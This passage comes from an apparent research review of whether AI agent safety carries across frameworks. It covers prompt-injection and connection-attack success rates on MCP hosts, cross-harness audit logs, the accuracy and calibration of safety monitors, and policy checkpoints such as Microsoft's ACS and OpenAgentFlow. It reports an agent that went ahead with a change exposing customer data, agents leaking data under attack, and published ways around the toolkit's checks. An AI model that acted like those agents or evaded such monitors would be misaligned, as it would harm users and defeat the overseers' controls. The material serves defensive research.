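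Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep the protocol and change the host application in *MCPSECBENCH*, a benchmark that first appeared in August 2025. They ran up to 17 types of attack, 15 times each, on Claude Desktop, an OpenAI-based host and the coding tool Cursor. The two attacks on the network connection succeeded every time on all three. Although the hosts share a protocol, they were not equally safe against direct prompt injection, which never succeeded on Claude Desktop but succeeded 26.7% of the time on the OpenAI host and every time on Cursor.

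These results can't be used to rank the hosts, because each ran a different model: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and whichever model Cursor chose by default. The 100% figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. A network attack of this kind tends either to work on a given set-up or not, so 15 laboratory repetitions are closer to one observation than to 15. The results also don't show that MCP is worse than function calling, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

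Both teams tested MCP before its July 2026 revision, which could affect attacks on connections and credentials. The revision seems less likely to change how a model responds to a hostile e-mail, since the model receives much the same text as before.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Experiments that keep the model and change the framework are less controlled than they sound, because replacing a framework changes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, the amount of history it keeps and the default settings all at once.

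Differences in instructions are the best-documented possible explanation. According to Feng and colleagues, Codex tells the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such guidance. Such wording can influence a model's decision without determining it. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but went ahead because it reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously, with approvals turned off, left no room to ask. In another Codex run, the same model decided that the same instructions didn't excuse ignoring safety, and it stopped.

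If this is the main cause, a company could fix the problem by editing a sentence, which is much easier than replacing a framework. Researchers could test this by adding that one instruction to Pi, or removing it from Codex, and changing nothing else. They could test the tool list and the amount of history the same way. Without such tests, a buyer can see from a table of attack success rates which combinations did badly, but not what to change.

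Keeping the model the same is difficult because changing the framework can also change the information the model receives. Feng and colleagues left out four pairings because Claude Code and Codex each discard the hidden reasoning of the other company's models when they replay a conversation. A Claude model in Codex would have had the same weights but lost its earlier reasoning at every step. Bai and colleagues suspect a related problem in HarnessRisk, where the harnesses seemed to differ in how they indicated to the model where a piece of text came from and who had authorised it. They note that reading individual transcripts cannot establish this as the cause.

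### What the results mean for an enforced rule

Together, the experiments give good evidence that a model's safe behaviour does not carry over unchanged from one framework to another. The effect of switching frameworks is often modest and occasionally huge, and nobody can yet predict which. A company that moves an agent to a new framework therefore has to test it again, even if it keeps the same model.

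None of this shows that an enforced rule would fail to carry over. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code with its permission checks skipped, and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox, so that the agents could make their own decisions. GLM-5.3's rate of 77.0% therefore measures what the model does in Codex without those restraints. As Feng and colleagues note, it does not indicate how often harm would occur with the sandbox on.

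The e-mail rule can carry over completely from one framework to another even when the model's behaviour does not. Suppose that, under attack, a model tries to e-mail a stranger in 20 of 100 runs in one framework and in 60 of 100 in another. Judged by behaviour, the second framework is three times as dangerous. But if both frameworks call the same check before every message, and the check blocks every outside recipient, no message to a stranger gets out in either.

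Behaviour matters again when enforcement has gaps. If the check misses one attempt in ten in both frameworks, strangers receive 2 messages per 100 runs in the first and 6 in the second, which is the same threefold difference as without the check, at a tenth of the size. A model that is more likely to attempt the forbidden action may also be more likely to try another route after a refusal, in which case the share of missed attempts would not stay at one in ten. Good enforcement makes the choice of framework less important, but only perfect enforcement would make it irrelevant, and then only for the harms that the rule covers.

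NemoClaw illustrates that last condition. It adds enforced limits on network traffic and file access to OpenClaw, yet attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 45.8% of cases, no less often than on OpenClaw itself. The restrictions may still have worked as intended, because Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if, for example, the attacker's false figures ended up in a draft that the user had asked for. A limit on network connections does not control the content of a permitted document.

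A smaller part of MCPSecBench comes closest, among these studies, to testing a portable control. Yang and colleagues added the same two protection systems, MCIP and FAN, to all three hosts and repeated the attacks that the systems might catch. MCIP cut the success rate of one data-theft attack from 100% to 0% on Claude Desktop, but only to 86.7% on the OpenAI host, and the rate stayed at 100% on Cursor. FAN cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 100% to 0% on Cursor, but only from 26.7% to 13.3% on the OpenAI host. In terms of the three levels of portability, both systems could be installed on every host, but their effect was not portable.

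This still does not show that enforcement depends on the framework. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the protection to the model, which became better at recognising attacks once the systems were in place. The effect of a control that advises the model depends on the model, and the three hosts ran three different models. A rule that simply refuses a call should depend less on the model. To test this, researchers would have to switch the same rule on and off for one model in two frameworks, and count attempted and completed violations separately. The number of attempts would show how the model's behaviour changes between frameworks, and the share completed would show whether the rule works equally well in both.

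## Experiments that carry logs and monitors between frameworks

If a model behaves differently from one framework to the next, a company will at least want to audit every framework the same way. It could convert all its records into one format or use a monitor that works with several. Researchers have converted records into a common format more than once, but only when they ran the agents themselves. It is less clear whether a monitor trained on one format works on another, because most experiments change the risks or rules along with the format.

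### One audit for several harnesses

HarnessAudit, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the same checks to runs from different frameworks. Its 210 tasks cover eight areas: finance, e-commerce, healthcare, office work, social interaction, daily life, legal compliance and software engineering. In a typical task, four or five agents with different roles process a refund or review an insurance request. The user's request is harmless, but an agent might open a record it doesn't need or pass private details to another agent that shouldn't have them.

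The main experiment has ten configurations: seven models in OpenClaw, two Claude models in Claude Code, and ChatGPT-5.4 in Codex. A multi-agent framework called Claw-Team coordinates the agents in all ten. Liu and colleagues also ran tasks on two other multi-agent frameworks, Google ADK and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Each product needed its own way of capturing what happened:

| Product | Source of the record | How a call and its result appear |
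|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Session files, one for each agent | `tool_use` and `tool_result` |
| Codex | Session files, matched to agents by working folder | `function_call` and `function_call_output` |
| OpenClaw | A transcript for each role | `toolCall` and `toolResult` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK | A wrapper around each tool, which writes the record during the run | Already in the common format |

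The common format has two kinds of action, tool calls and messages between agents. With invented values and simplified field names, the e-mail to Alice would look like this:

```json
{"type": "tool_call", "run": "r17", "sequence": 42,
 "time": "2026-05-11T09:30:04Z",
 "agent": "agent_3", "role": "vendor_coordinator",
 "tool": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"recipient": "alice@ourcompany.example"},
 "result": "sent",
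 "source": {"harness": "codex", "file": "...", "line": 118}}
```

The record of a message between agents contains the sender, recipient and text instead of a tool, its arguments and a result. One program could check records from all five products against the plain e-mail rule by reading the recipient. It could also check the stricter rule, because the sequence numbers show whether the agent opened a confidential file before sending the message.

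Liu and colleagues also save the state of the environment before and after each run, so they don't have to depend on the agents' own accounts. For most tasks that state includes a database, and for software tasks it includes the edited files, which the researchers can test. The agents see their role, the goal and their tools, but not the audit rules. The checks run only after the agents have finished, so anyone with the saved evidence can repeat them without running the agents again.

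### Results for tools, resources and information flow

HarnessAudit scores each run from 0 to 1 on three channels. The tool channel covers ordinary tools, and the resource channel covers tools that open files, records or other protected data. In both, a call to a tool forbidden for that role costs 0.30 and a call to an unnecessary one costs 0.15. The information channel applies similar deductions when agents contact the wrong colleague or disclose sensitive data. These are the scores for the three models that ran in two harnesses:

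| Model and harness | Tools | Resources | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The average scores across all ten configurations are 0.57 for tools, 0.32 for resources and 0.58 for information flow, and resources scored lowest in every configuration. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents tend to choose a reasonable tool and then apply it to the wrong record. But the resource score counts calls to data tools that the role should not use, not choices of the wrong record, which are scored separately. Agents also have more chances to lose points on resources, because an average task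 has 38 rules about data tools and 17 about ordinary ones.

The results for the information channel are easier to interpret. In a comparison of single agents with teams, the teams scored 0.84 on contacting only permitted colleagues but 0.58 on limiting what they told them. So the agents mostly wrote to the right recipient but disclosed too much, which a rule restricting recipients would not catch.

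Each configuration ran each task once, so small gaps between harnesses mean little. The agents also had not been shown the rules they broke, so the scores reflect how well agents judge the limits of their role, not whether they would obey a stated limit or whether a framework could enforce one.

### What the conversion depended on

Besides renaming fields, the adapters had to find each product's session files, work out which agent had written which file, pair every call with its result, and turn a message sent to a whole team into one message for each recipient. Someone has to update the adapters whenever a maker changes its files.

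A converted record can also be wrong if the original is incomplete. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may never run a command that appears in the agent's trace, and may return only part of the output to the model. It addresses this with a second trace, which records the harness's own functions and shares identifiers with the first. HarnessAudit flags a run whose trace has no tool calls and no final answer, but a trace missing two of forty calls would pass that check.

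Liu and colleagues supplied the same tools to every harness, so the fields hardly differed in meaning. A company with mail tools from three suppliers would first have to reconcile differences in what the tools' fields mean.

The researchers also had access that an outside auditor may lack. They ran the agents on their own systems, could read the session files and wrap the tools in the two libraries, and kept the final database. An auditor may get only an exported log, which would omit the recipient under OpenTelemetry's default settings. The auditor would not automatically have the rules either. HarnessAudit has 11,586 entries that state which role may use which tool, and a company's own policy may be less detailed.

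*A²E* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) provides a second working example. The system runs 23 benchmarks on nine frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and records the runs as OpenTelemetry-compatible spans. It uses one adapter for each framework and each benchmark, about 32 in total, instead of the 207 needed to connect every pair separately. This is the saving expected from a common interface. But each framework still needs its own adapter, and AutoGen needed a separate software environment because its components conflicted with the rest. The system mainly compares how well agents work, so it provides little evidence on whether the converted records would satisfy a safety audit.

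Other researchers have chosen different common formats to suit their studies. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reduces every step to two fields, its source and its content as text. Almost any log can easily be converted to this format, but a program checking recipients would have to find the address inside the text. *HarnessSafe* (2026) keeps the raw output of each harness alongside other evidence, so a researcher can correct a faulty conversion later.

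*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a schema that links an agent's method calls, written reasoning and interactions with outside systems. Its software wraps the methods of a Python agent, so it would suit a library better than a finished product whose code the customer can't access. The paper describes a design and reports no experiment.

### How to score a monitor

Once a log is readable, a fixed program can check it against the e-mail rule, but a rule like "don't reveal anything damaging" needs a monitor that interprets text, usually a language model trained to label its input safe or unsafe. Researchers mostly score such monitors with two measures.

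F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 traces are unsafe, and a monitor flags 25 traces, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and its F1 is 67 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Calibration error measures how far a monitor's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a monitor reports 90% confidence on 100 verdicts and 60 are right, the error is 30 points. Calibration matters because operators often act automatically on confident verdicts and send the others to a person.

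### UniGuard's five versions of a case

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, published in October, tried to train a monitor that doesn't depend on the form of its input. They started with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and gave each up to five forms. A leak of customer data, for instance, could appear as:

- a prompt, in which a user asks for the data
- a response, in which the model reveals it
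- a conversation that leads up to the disclosure over several turns
- an agent trace, in which a tool call sends the data out
- a multi-agent trace, in which one agent fetches the data and another sends it

A language model wrote the conversations and traces, imitating the styles of LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Pham and colleagues then used 8,482 examples to develop UniGuard from Qwen3Guard, an existing monitor with 0.6 billion parameters. The training rewards correct labels, and it also pulls together the model's internal representations of different forms of a case when they have the same label. A third component penalises misplaced confidence. If c is the monitor's confidence in one form, and r is the average probability it gives the correct label in the case's other forms, the penalty is

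0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

Overconfidence therefore incurs twice the penalty of underconfidence of the same size. Pham and colleagues chose this because a person can review a low-confidence verdict, whereas a confident mistake passes without review.

They tested the result on three benchmarks with unfamiliar inputs. Each table cell gives F1, then calibration error. GPT-5.2 has no calibration figure because its interface does not supply the probabilities needed to calculate one.

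| Monitor | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (prompts and responses) | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (prompts and responses) | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| AgentDoG (agent traces) | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard (policy violations) | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| DynaGuard (user-written policies) | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
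| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 / – | 81.8 / – | 76.9 / – |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

The specialised monitors did best on the kind of input they were built for. PolicyGuard fell the most, from 87.6 on its own benchmark to 7.1 on ATBench, while AgentDoG and DynaGuard lost between 5 and 16 points outside their own benchmarks. Every public monitor that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one benchmark. UniGuard had the lowest calibration error on every benchmark but never the highest F1, and PolicyGuard beat it by 23 points on policy violations.

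UniGuard's average F1 was 45.12 points higher than that of the monitor it started from. Most of that gain came from ordinary training on the same examples, without the special training method, which raised the average from 23.6 to 55.7. Adding the other two components raised it to 68.7. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training the monitor on agent traces, since it had previously seen only prompts and responses.

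The calibration result has a clearer practical use. Pham and colleagues used their own data to set a confidence threshold at which the monitor would decide at least 80% of cases and leave the rest for review. On ATBench, UniGuard decided 73% of cases, while a version without the confidence penalty decided 34%. With the second version, a company that had planned to review a fifth of its cases would have had to review about two thirds.

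### A new log format, a new policy or a new kind of harm

Only ATBench tests whether a monitor can handle a new log format, as it would have to when moved between frameworks. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a written policy with each case and test whether a monitor can apply a new rule. That ability would help with the e-mail rule, but it is different from handling a new log format.

The evidence is weak even on ATBench. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate the 1,000 traces in *ATBench*, all in a single format. Of these, 497 are unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every trace would have a precision of 49.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.4, the same F1 as UniGuard. Many combinations of errors give that F1, so UniGuard may not flag everything, but the score alone is no evidence that it can tell safe traces from unsafe ones.

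UniGuard's training data did not include this log layout, but it did cover most of the same kinds of failure. Its training traces and ATBench each cover 14 types of failure, with close counterparts for errors such as choosing a malicious tool or trusting a tool's output without checking it. Pham and colleagues limit their claim to new interfaces and say it does not extend to new tools or new areas of risk.

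The five forms also may not describe the same case. In one example from the paper, the original is a harmless answer about how to give a good presentation at work, but the agent trace made from it shows an agent deleting all of a user's presentation files and is labeled "unsafe". The experiment therefore can't show whether a monitor would give the same verdict on a single run if two frameworks recorded it differently.

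Synthetic training data is less of a worry than it may seem, because what a monitor learns from it can evidently carry over to real traces in at least one case. The practical reason for using it, according to *StepGuard* (2026), is that real unsafe runs are too rare to train monitors that judge single steps. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 generated traces, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%.

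### The same monitors on OpenClaw and Codex traces

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) test the log format more closely in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*. They built one set of traces in the style of OpenClaw and another in the style of Codex, and gave both to the same monitors. Recall is a better measure than F1 for comparing the two sets, because F1 also depends on how many traces are unsafe, which differs between them.

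| Monitor | Unsafe OpenClaw traces caught | Unsafe Codex traces caught |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (general model) | 88% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60% | 34% |
| ShieldAgent | 43% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 23% | 7% |

Most of the specialised monitors did worse on the Codex traces, which fits what Pham and colleagues found. The exception was AgentDoG, which was trained on agent traces in general and whose recall barely changed. This suggests that a monitor trained on enough agent traces of some kind may not need training on every product's format.

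AgentDoG had advantages, though, because it comes from the same research group as the two benchmarks, and its wider project shares their data-generation method and risk classification. The content also changed with the format, since the OpenClaw traces involve messages, accounts and sessions, while the Codex traces involve code repositories and shell commands. Llama Guard 3 may have missed unsafe Codex traces because it couldn't interpret the log format or because it hadn't learned to recognize dangerous shell commands.

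*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 monitors and found that a model's written reasoning was much harder for them to judge than prompts or final answers. Reasoning is not a tool log, but the result adds some independent support for the general pattern that a monitor's score on one kind of text may not apply to another.

Converting the logs first might avoid much of the problem, since a monitor would then have to handle only one format. Li and colleagues take this approach in principle, with a monitor that reads each log after it has been converted to a common format. To find out whether conversion makes the monitor less accurate, researchers could run the same tasks in two frameworks, convert both sets of logs, and compare the monitor's error rates.

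### From recorded traces to live use

All the scores for ATBench and its two offshoots come from completed traces. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to judge an action before the agent takes it, with only part of the trace available. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared these two conditions for monitors that look for reasoning errors. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on sound and faulty traces, was 0.637 with the whole trace and 0.614 when they judged it step by step. They missed 38% of errors with the whole trace and 42% step by step. These differences are small, and the step-by-step test changed several things at once.

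False alarms are likely to be the bigger problem, because a live monitor can raise one at every step. If it flags 2% of harmless steps, and the mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 17% of harmless runs with nine steps and 64% of those with fifty.

The benchmarks also contain a far higher share of unsafe traces than a company should expect to see. AgentDoG wrongly flagged about 28% of the safe Codex traces, based on figures from Yang and colleagues. If it performed equally well in a company where one run in 1,000 is unsafe, it would catch 92% of the unsafe runs, but reviewers would have to check about 300 false alarms for each unsafe run it caught.

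After a move to a new framework, the company could not tell from its dashboard whether the monitor still worked. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system built for production use, warns that the rates at which a monitor allows and blocks actions are not error rates. If a monitor blocks half as many e-mails after the move, the agents may have become safer, or the monitor may be missing more e-mails that it should block. To find out, somebody has to label a sample of the new traces by hand, including some the monitor allowed.

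## Portable controls that have been built and tested

During 2026, developers released several systems meant to apply one set of rules to agents built in different ways. Three of them apply the rules at different points between the model and the outside world: Microsoft's Agent Control Specification inside the framework, OpenAgentFlow at a checkpoint shared by several agents, and ActPlane in the operating system. If any of them works, the variety of frameworks does not rule out portable controls, though it may still make them expensive or incomplete.

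### One policy file for the whole agent loop

Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June 2026 as an open-source module of its Agent Governance Toolkit. In the launch article, Microsoft reports that customers had been combining prompts, custom code, classifiers and framework hooks, and had to rewrite the same policy for every framework. ACS is meant to define when a framework should call a policy engine and what information it should send. General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent can decide whether a request is permitted, but they define neither of these things because they have no model of an agent's loop.

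An administrator writes a manifest, a file that assigns policies to eight interception points:

| Interception point | When the check runs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the agent starts | Refuse to start without a working log |
| `input` | Before the model sees the user's request | Reject a forbidden kind of task |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its full context | Remove personal data |
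| `post_model_call` | Before the framework acts on the model's answer | Stop a forbidden plan |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Check an e-mail's recipient |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a result returns to the model | Mark a file as confidential |
| `output` | Before the final answer leaves the agent | Redact an account number |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session ends | Complete the audit record |

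At each point, the host (the framework or the program around it) sends the ACS engine a snapshot of what the agent is doing. The engine turns the snapshot into a standard policy input. For an e-mail to a stranger it would look roughly like this:

```json
{"intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
 "policy_target": {"kind": "tool_args",
                   "value": {"to": "sam@elsewhere.example"}},
 "snapshot": {"...": "all the context the host supplied"},
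 "annotations": {"...": "findings of classifiers or other checks"},
 "tool": {"name": "send_email", "clearance": "internal"}}
```

The policy returns one of four verdicts. `allow` lets the action proceed, `deny` blocks it, `warn` lets it proceed but records or displays a warning, and `escalate` sends it to someone for approval. Microsoft's later documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, adds a fifth verdict, `transform`, which replaces the content, for example with a redacted version. If the engine fails, it returns `deny`. If there is nobody to approve an escalated action, the host must block it. The engine only decides on a verdict, so these controls depend on the host to carry it out.

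ACS also fills part of a gap in OpenTelemetry, whose conventions have no field for a permission decision or the rule that produced it. The ACS engine emits both, with a reason code. It leaves out tool arguments by default, so an auditor could see that a rule blocked an e-mail but would need another record to find the recipient.

### The e-mail rule in Python and Node

Microsoft's own worked example happens to be an agent that must not e-mail outsiders. With different names and some fields left out, the manifest could look like this:

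```yaml
policies:
  outside_mail:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./rules
    query: data.mail.verdict
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    policy:
      id: outside_mail
```

The manifest says where to find the tool's name and arguments in the snapshot, and which rule to apply to them. The rule itself is in a separate file, written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent:

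```rego
package mail

default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "outside_recipient"} if {
    input.tool.name == "send_email"
    not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@ourcompany.example")
}
```

A Python program and a program for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, can load these same two files. Each program passes in a snapshot with the tool's name and arguments. In Microsoft's example, both get `deny` for an outside address. The text of the rule moved between the two languages unchanged, which the permission settings of Claude Code and Codex did not allow.

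The matching verdicts are also less surprising because the Python and Node packages load the same Rust engine. They could disagree only if the wrapper code introduced a difference. Microsoft has conformance tests for this. According to the launch article, they give the .NET and Rust packages the same snapshots and check that the verdicts are identical. If a policy relies on a classifier's findings, the verdict is the same only when the classifier gives the same answer each time. Because every language uses the same engine, a mistake in it would affect them all.

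### What each framework has to supply

The conformance tests start from identical snapshots, but in real use each framework's adapter builds its own snapshots, which reintroduces differences between frameworks.

Suppose a second mail tool calls the recipient field `recipient` instead of `to`. The rule above then finds no address ending in the company's domain, so it blocks every message, including the one to Alice, and users would soon complain. But an administrator could instead have written the rule to deny a message when `to` contains an outside domain. With `to` missing, that version finds no outside domain and falls back on its default, `allow`, so every message goes out. In Rego a missing field is not necessarily an error, so the engine's rule for failures would not help. The engine would return the same wrong verdict for the same input in every language.

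The stricter rule, which forbids outside e-mail once the agent has read a confidential file, requires more work from the host because the engine keeps no memory between calls. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide to the engine, the host must track where information came from and include the labels in later snapshots. For example, when the agent opens a salary file, the policy at `post_tool_call` can return the label "confidential". The host then has to keep that label throughout the session, pass it to any sub-agent, and include it in the snapshot when the agent tries to send mail. If one framework's adapter drops the label, the policy receives a snapshot with no sign that the agent has read anything sensitive.

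How much the adapters supply is therefore the main question about enforcement. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft specification for the wider toolkit whose printed date is earlier than the toolkit's release, covers ten frameworks. The contract attaches to each through whatever hook the framework already has, and those hooks are in quite different places:

| Framework | Where the adapter attaches | What to watch for |
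|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Middleware in one agent | Developers must install it in every agent |
| CrewAI | Hooks for the whole process | Affects every crew in that process |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Hooks on the run | These include `on_tool_start`, which is meant for observation |
| Anthropic's interface | The request to the model | Attaches to the model call instead of the tool |

The entry for the OpenAI kit needs testing before anyone relies on it. An adapter might be able to stop the whole run by raising an error in `on_tool_start`, but that is cruder than refusing one e-mail and letting the agent continue.

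The contract gives every adapter a common request format with the tool's name, its arguments, identifiers for the call and the agent, and a free-form field for anything else. The standard context sent to an outside policy engine includes the agent, the type of action, the tool's name and the arguments. Adapters "should" add information specific to their framework. The standard context is enough for the plain e-mail rule, but it isn't guaranteed to include the history that the stricter rule needs.

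### What conformance covers

The toolkit has its own conformance tests, separate from the comparison of ACS verdicts. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* defines three levels. The lowest requires an implementation to intercept every tool call before it runs, give the same decision for the same input, block the call if an error occurs, and keep a log that shows whether it has been altered. The middle level adds the adapter contract, agent identity and checks on MCP calls, and the highest adds isolation and keys held in secure hardware.

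Test coverage varies by language. Microsoft lists all nine test files for the Python version. It rates the TypeScript and .NET versions at the middle level, which covers six specifications, but lists tests for three of them in TypeScript and two in .NET. Neither list includes tests for the adapter contract, so the published evidence that adapters behave alike comes from the Python version.

Passing every test does not establish complete mediation, because a company's own code determines whether its agents send every call to the adapter.

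The project also has two vocabularies for decisions. The toolkit's conformance rules permit only ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DEFER, while ACS uses `allow`, `deny`, `warn`, `escalate` and `transform`. Some pairs match easily, such as MODIFY and `transform`, but it is less clear how to map `warn`. A translation layer can convert between the two, but the toolkit was supposed to spare its users that kind of work.

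### Versions and adoption

ACS is still a public preview, and Microsoft warns that details of the manifest may change. Some already have. The launch version let a verdict carry additional effects such as redaction, but the toolkit's version replaced these with `transform`, so a policy that used them needs rewriting. The .NET package reached version 0.3.1-beta.1 on 27 July 2026, with adapters for Semantic Kernel, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and a general Microsoft interface to chat models. That version had 215 downloads by late August, according to Microsoft's *AgentControlSpecification 0.3.1-beta.1*. Downloads of the Python and Node packages could be much higher, since most agent developers do not use .NET.

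Microsoft launched the older and better-known toolkit around it in April 2026, with seven packages in five languages. In *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft said it hoped to move the project to a foundation. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review of version 4.1.0, found about 6,180 GitHub stars but no cited production deployments. It also found that contributions came mainly from one maintainer and that the project had not yet moved to a foundation. Microsoft's conformance page, however, lists one outside implementation as in production, a check on tool calls for Google ADK by the company Dayos. Rubinlake recommends a trial on one non-critical agent.

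Rubinlake also notes limits that the project itself documents. The toolkit does not detect prompt injection, and it does not connect a series of individually permitted actions, such as reading a database and then posting to a chat channel. ACS can express a rule about such a series only if the host supplies the history. Independent testers have published 15 ways around the toolkit's checks, though they thought its architecture was sound in principle.

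Several companies, including IBM, KPMG and CrewAI, have endorsed ACS. Their statements are promotional and contain no measurements, but CrewAI's matters somewhat more because the company makes a framework and could build in support for ACS. Geordie, which sells controls for agents, says its product can import and export policies in formats aligned with ACS, which would let users move the text of a rule between products from different companies.

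According to Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, the security company Zenity launched a rival with the same initials, the Agent Control Standard, six days before Microsoft's launch. Zenity's standard also checks actions at set points and returns a verdict. A company that asks a supplier for "ACS support" may have to say which one it means.

### OpenAgentFlow and the shared checkpoint

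A check inside one framework may have no record of what an agent in another framework did earlier. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, so detecting the leak requires a record of all three.

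OpenAgentFlow, published in September 2026, therefore puts a single checkpoint between the agents and whatever carries out their actions. The actions may be tool calls, requests to a programming interface, or taps and typing on a screen. A small program for each channel converts the pending action into a common record, called an AgentEvent:

e = ⟨s, a, c, τ, o, p, π, m, t⟩

For the e-mail to Alice, the nine fields would contain something like this:

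| Symbol | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Session | The employee's request |
| a | Agent | Office assistant |
| c | Channel | Tool |
| τ | Type of action | Tool call |
| o | Target | Mail server |
| p | Payload | Recipient, subject, text |
| π | Provenance | The text came from the meeting notes |
| m | Other context | Policies for this session |
| t | Time | 09:30 |

The checkpoint uses this record only to decide whether to allow an action. If it allows the action, the request continues in its original format, so the tools and agents don't have to adopt a new one.

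The decision has up to four stages. The first applies explicit rules about who may do what, and can deny an e-mail from an agent that isn't allowed to send any. The second examines the content and its origin. If a contacts tool returned a phone number earlier in the session and that number now appears in the body of an e-mail, this stage can connect the two even if a different agent is sending it. Simple cases end after the second stage. The third assesses the meaning of actions that the rules have not settled, and the fourth makes the final ruling on those that remain unclear or that a rule has marked for review. At any stage, the checkpoint can allow, deny or rewrite an action.

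The checkpoint uses the programs attached to each channel to determine where information came from, rather than relying on the agent's account, so a compromised agent cannot clear a document by claiming that it came from a public source. But the method looks for recognisable values such as phone numbers and addresses. It tolerates changes in spacing and punctuation, but can lose track when an agent paraphrases or disguises the content. An administrator protecting a confidential strategy paper would do better with the stricter e-mail rule, which applies whatever the message contains.

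### What the OpenAgentFlow results measure

Chen and colleagues first tested the checkpoint on 300 cases of their own, 172 that it should deny and 128 that it should allow. It was right in 282 (94.00%). It blocked 164 of the 172 attacks (95.35%) and wrongly blocked 10 of the 128 legitimate actions (7.81%).

Most of those 18 errors were in the 20 cases designed to be hard, which are ten disguised leaks and ten harmless values that look sensitive, such as order numbers that resemble phone numbers. The other 280 cases are mostly straightforward, so the 94% depends a good deal on how many hard cases the team included. The first two stages alone got 280 of the 300 right. AgentSpec, an existing rule system, got 279 once the researchers gave it the full session history. The benefit seems to come mainly from the shared history, which several designs could provide.

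The external test is stronger evidence. It uses 1,220 recorded cases from a benchmark by another group, each with a user's request, the history so far and a tool call waiting to run. OpenAgentFlow's accuracy was 97.62%. It caught 96.59% of the unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones. The fourth stage in this test was a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and the researchers also had the same model judge every case without the earlier stages:

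| | Unsafe actions missed (of 352) | Safe actions interrupted (of 868) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 99 |
| OpenAgentFlow with the same model | 12 | 17 |

The staged check caused far fewer needless interruptions but missed seven more unsafe actions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed action would do. The staged check also used less computing, because only 502 of the 1,220 cases went to the model for a final decision.

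Neither test ran the same agent in two frameworks. The 300 cases in the suite were already in the AgentEvent format, so an adapter that put the recipient in the wrong field could not have lowered the score. The tests measure the quality of the decision once the checkpoint has a correct record, but they provide little evidence of how reliably different frameworks would produce that record.

The Android runs test more of the path. The team ran 100 tasks on an emulated phone, 60 of them through the screen and the rest through programming interfaces or calls planned by a language model. Two runs left no usable record. In the other 98, the checkpoint's decision matched the task's label 90.82% of the time, or 92.86% after the researchers corrected labels where the agent had strayed from its task. The checkpoint blocked 33 of 40 attacks (82.50%) and wrongly blocked 3.45% of legitimate tasks. With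 only 40 attacks, the true blocking rate could plausibly be from 68% to 91%. Still, one checkpoint handled several very different ways of acting on a live system, which is harder than handling two Python libraries.

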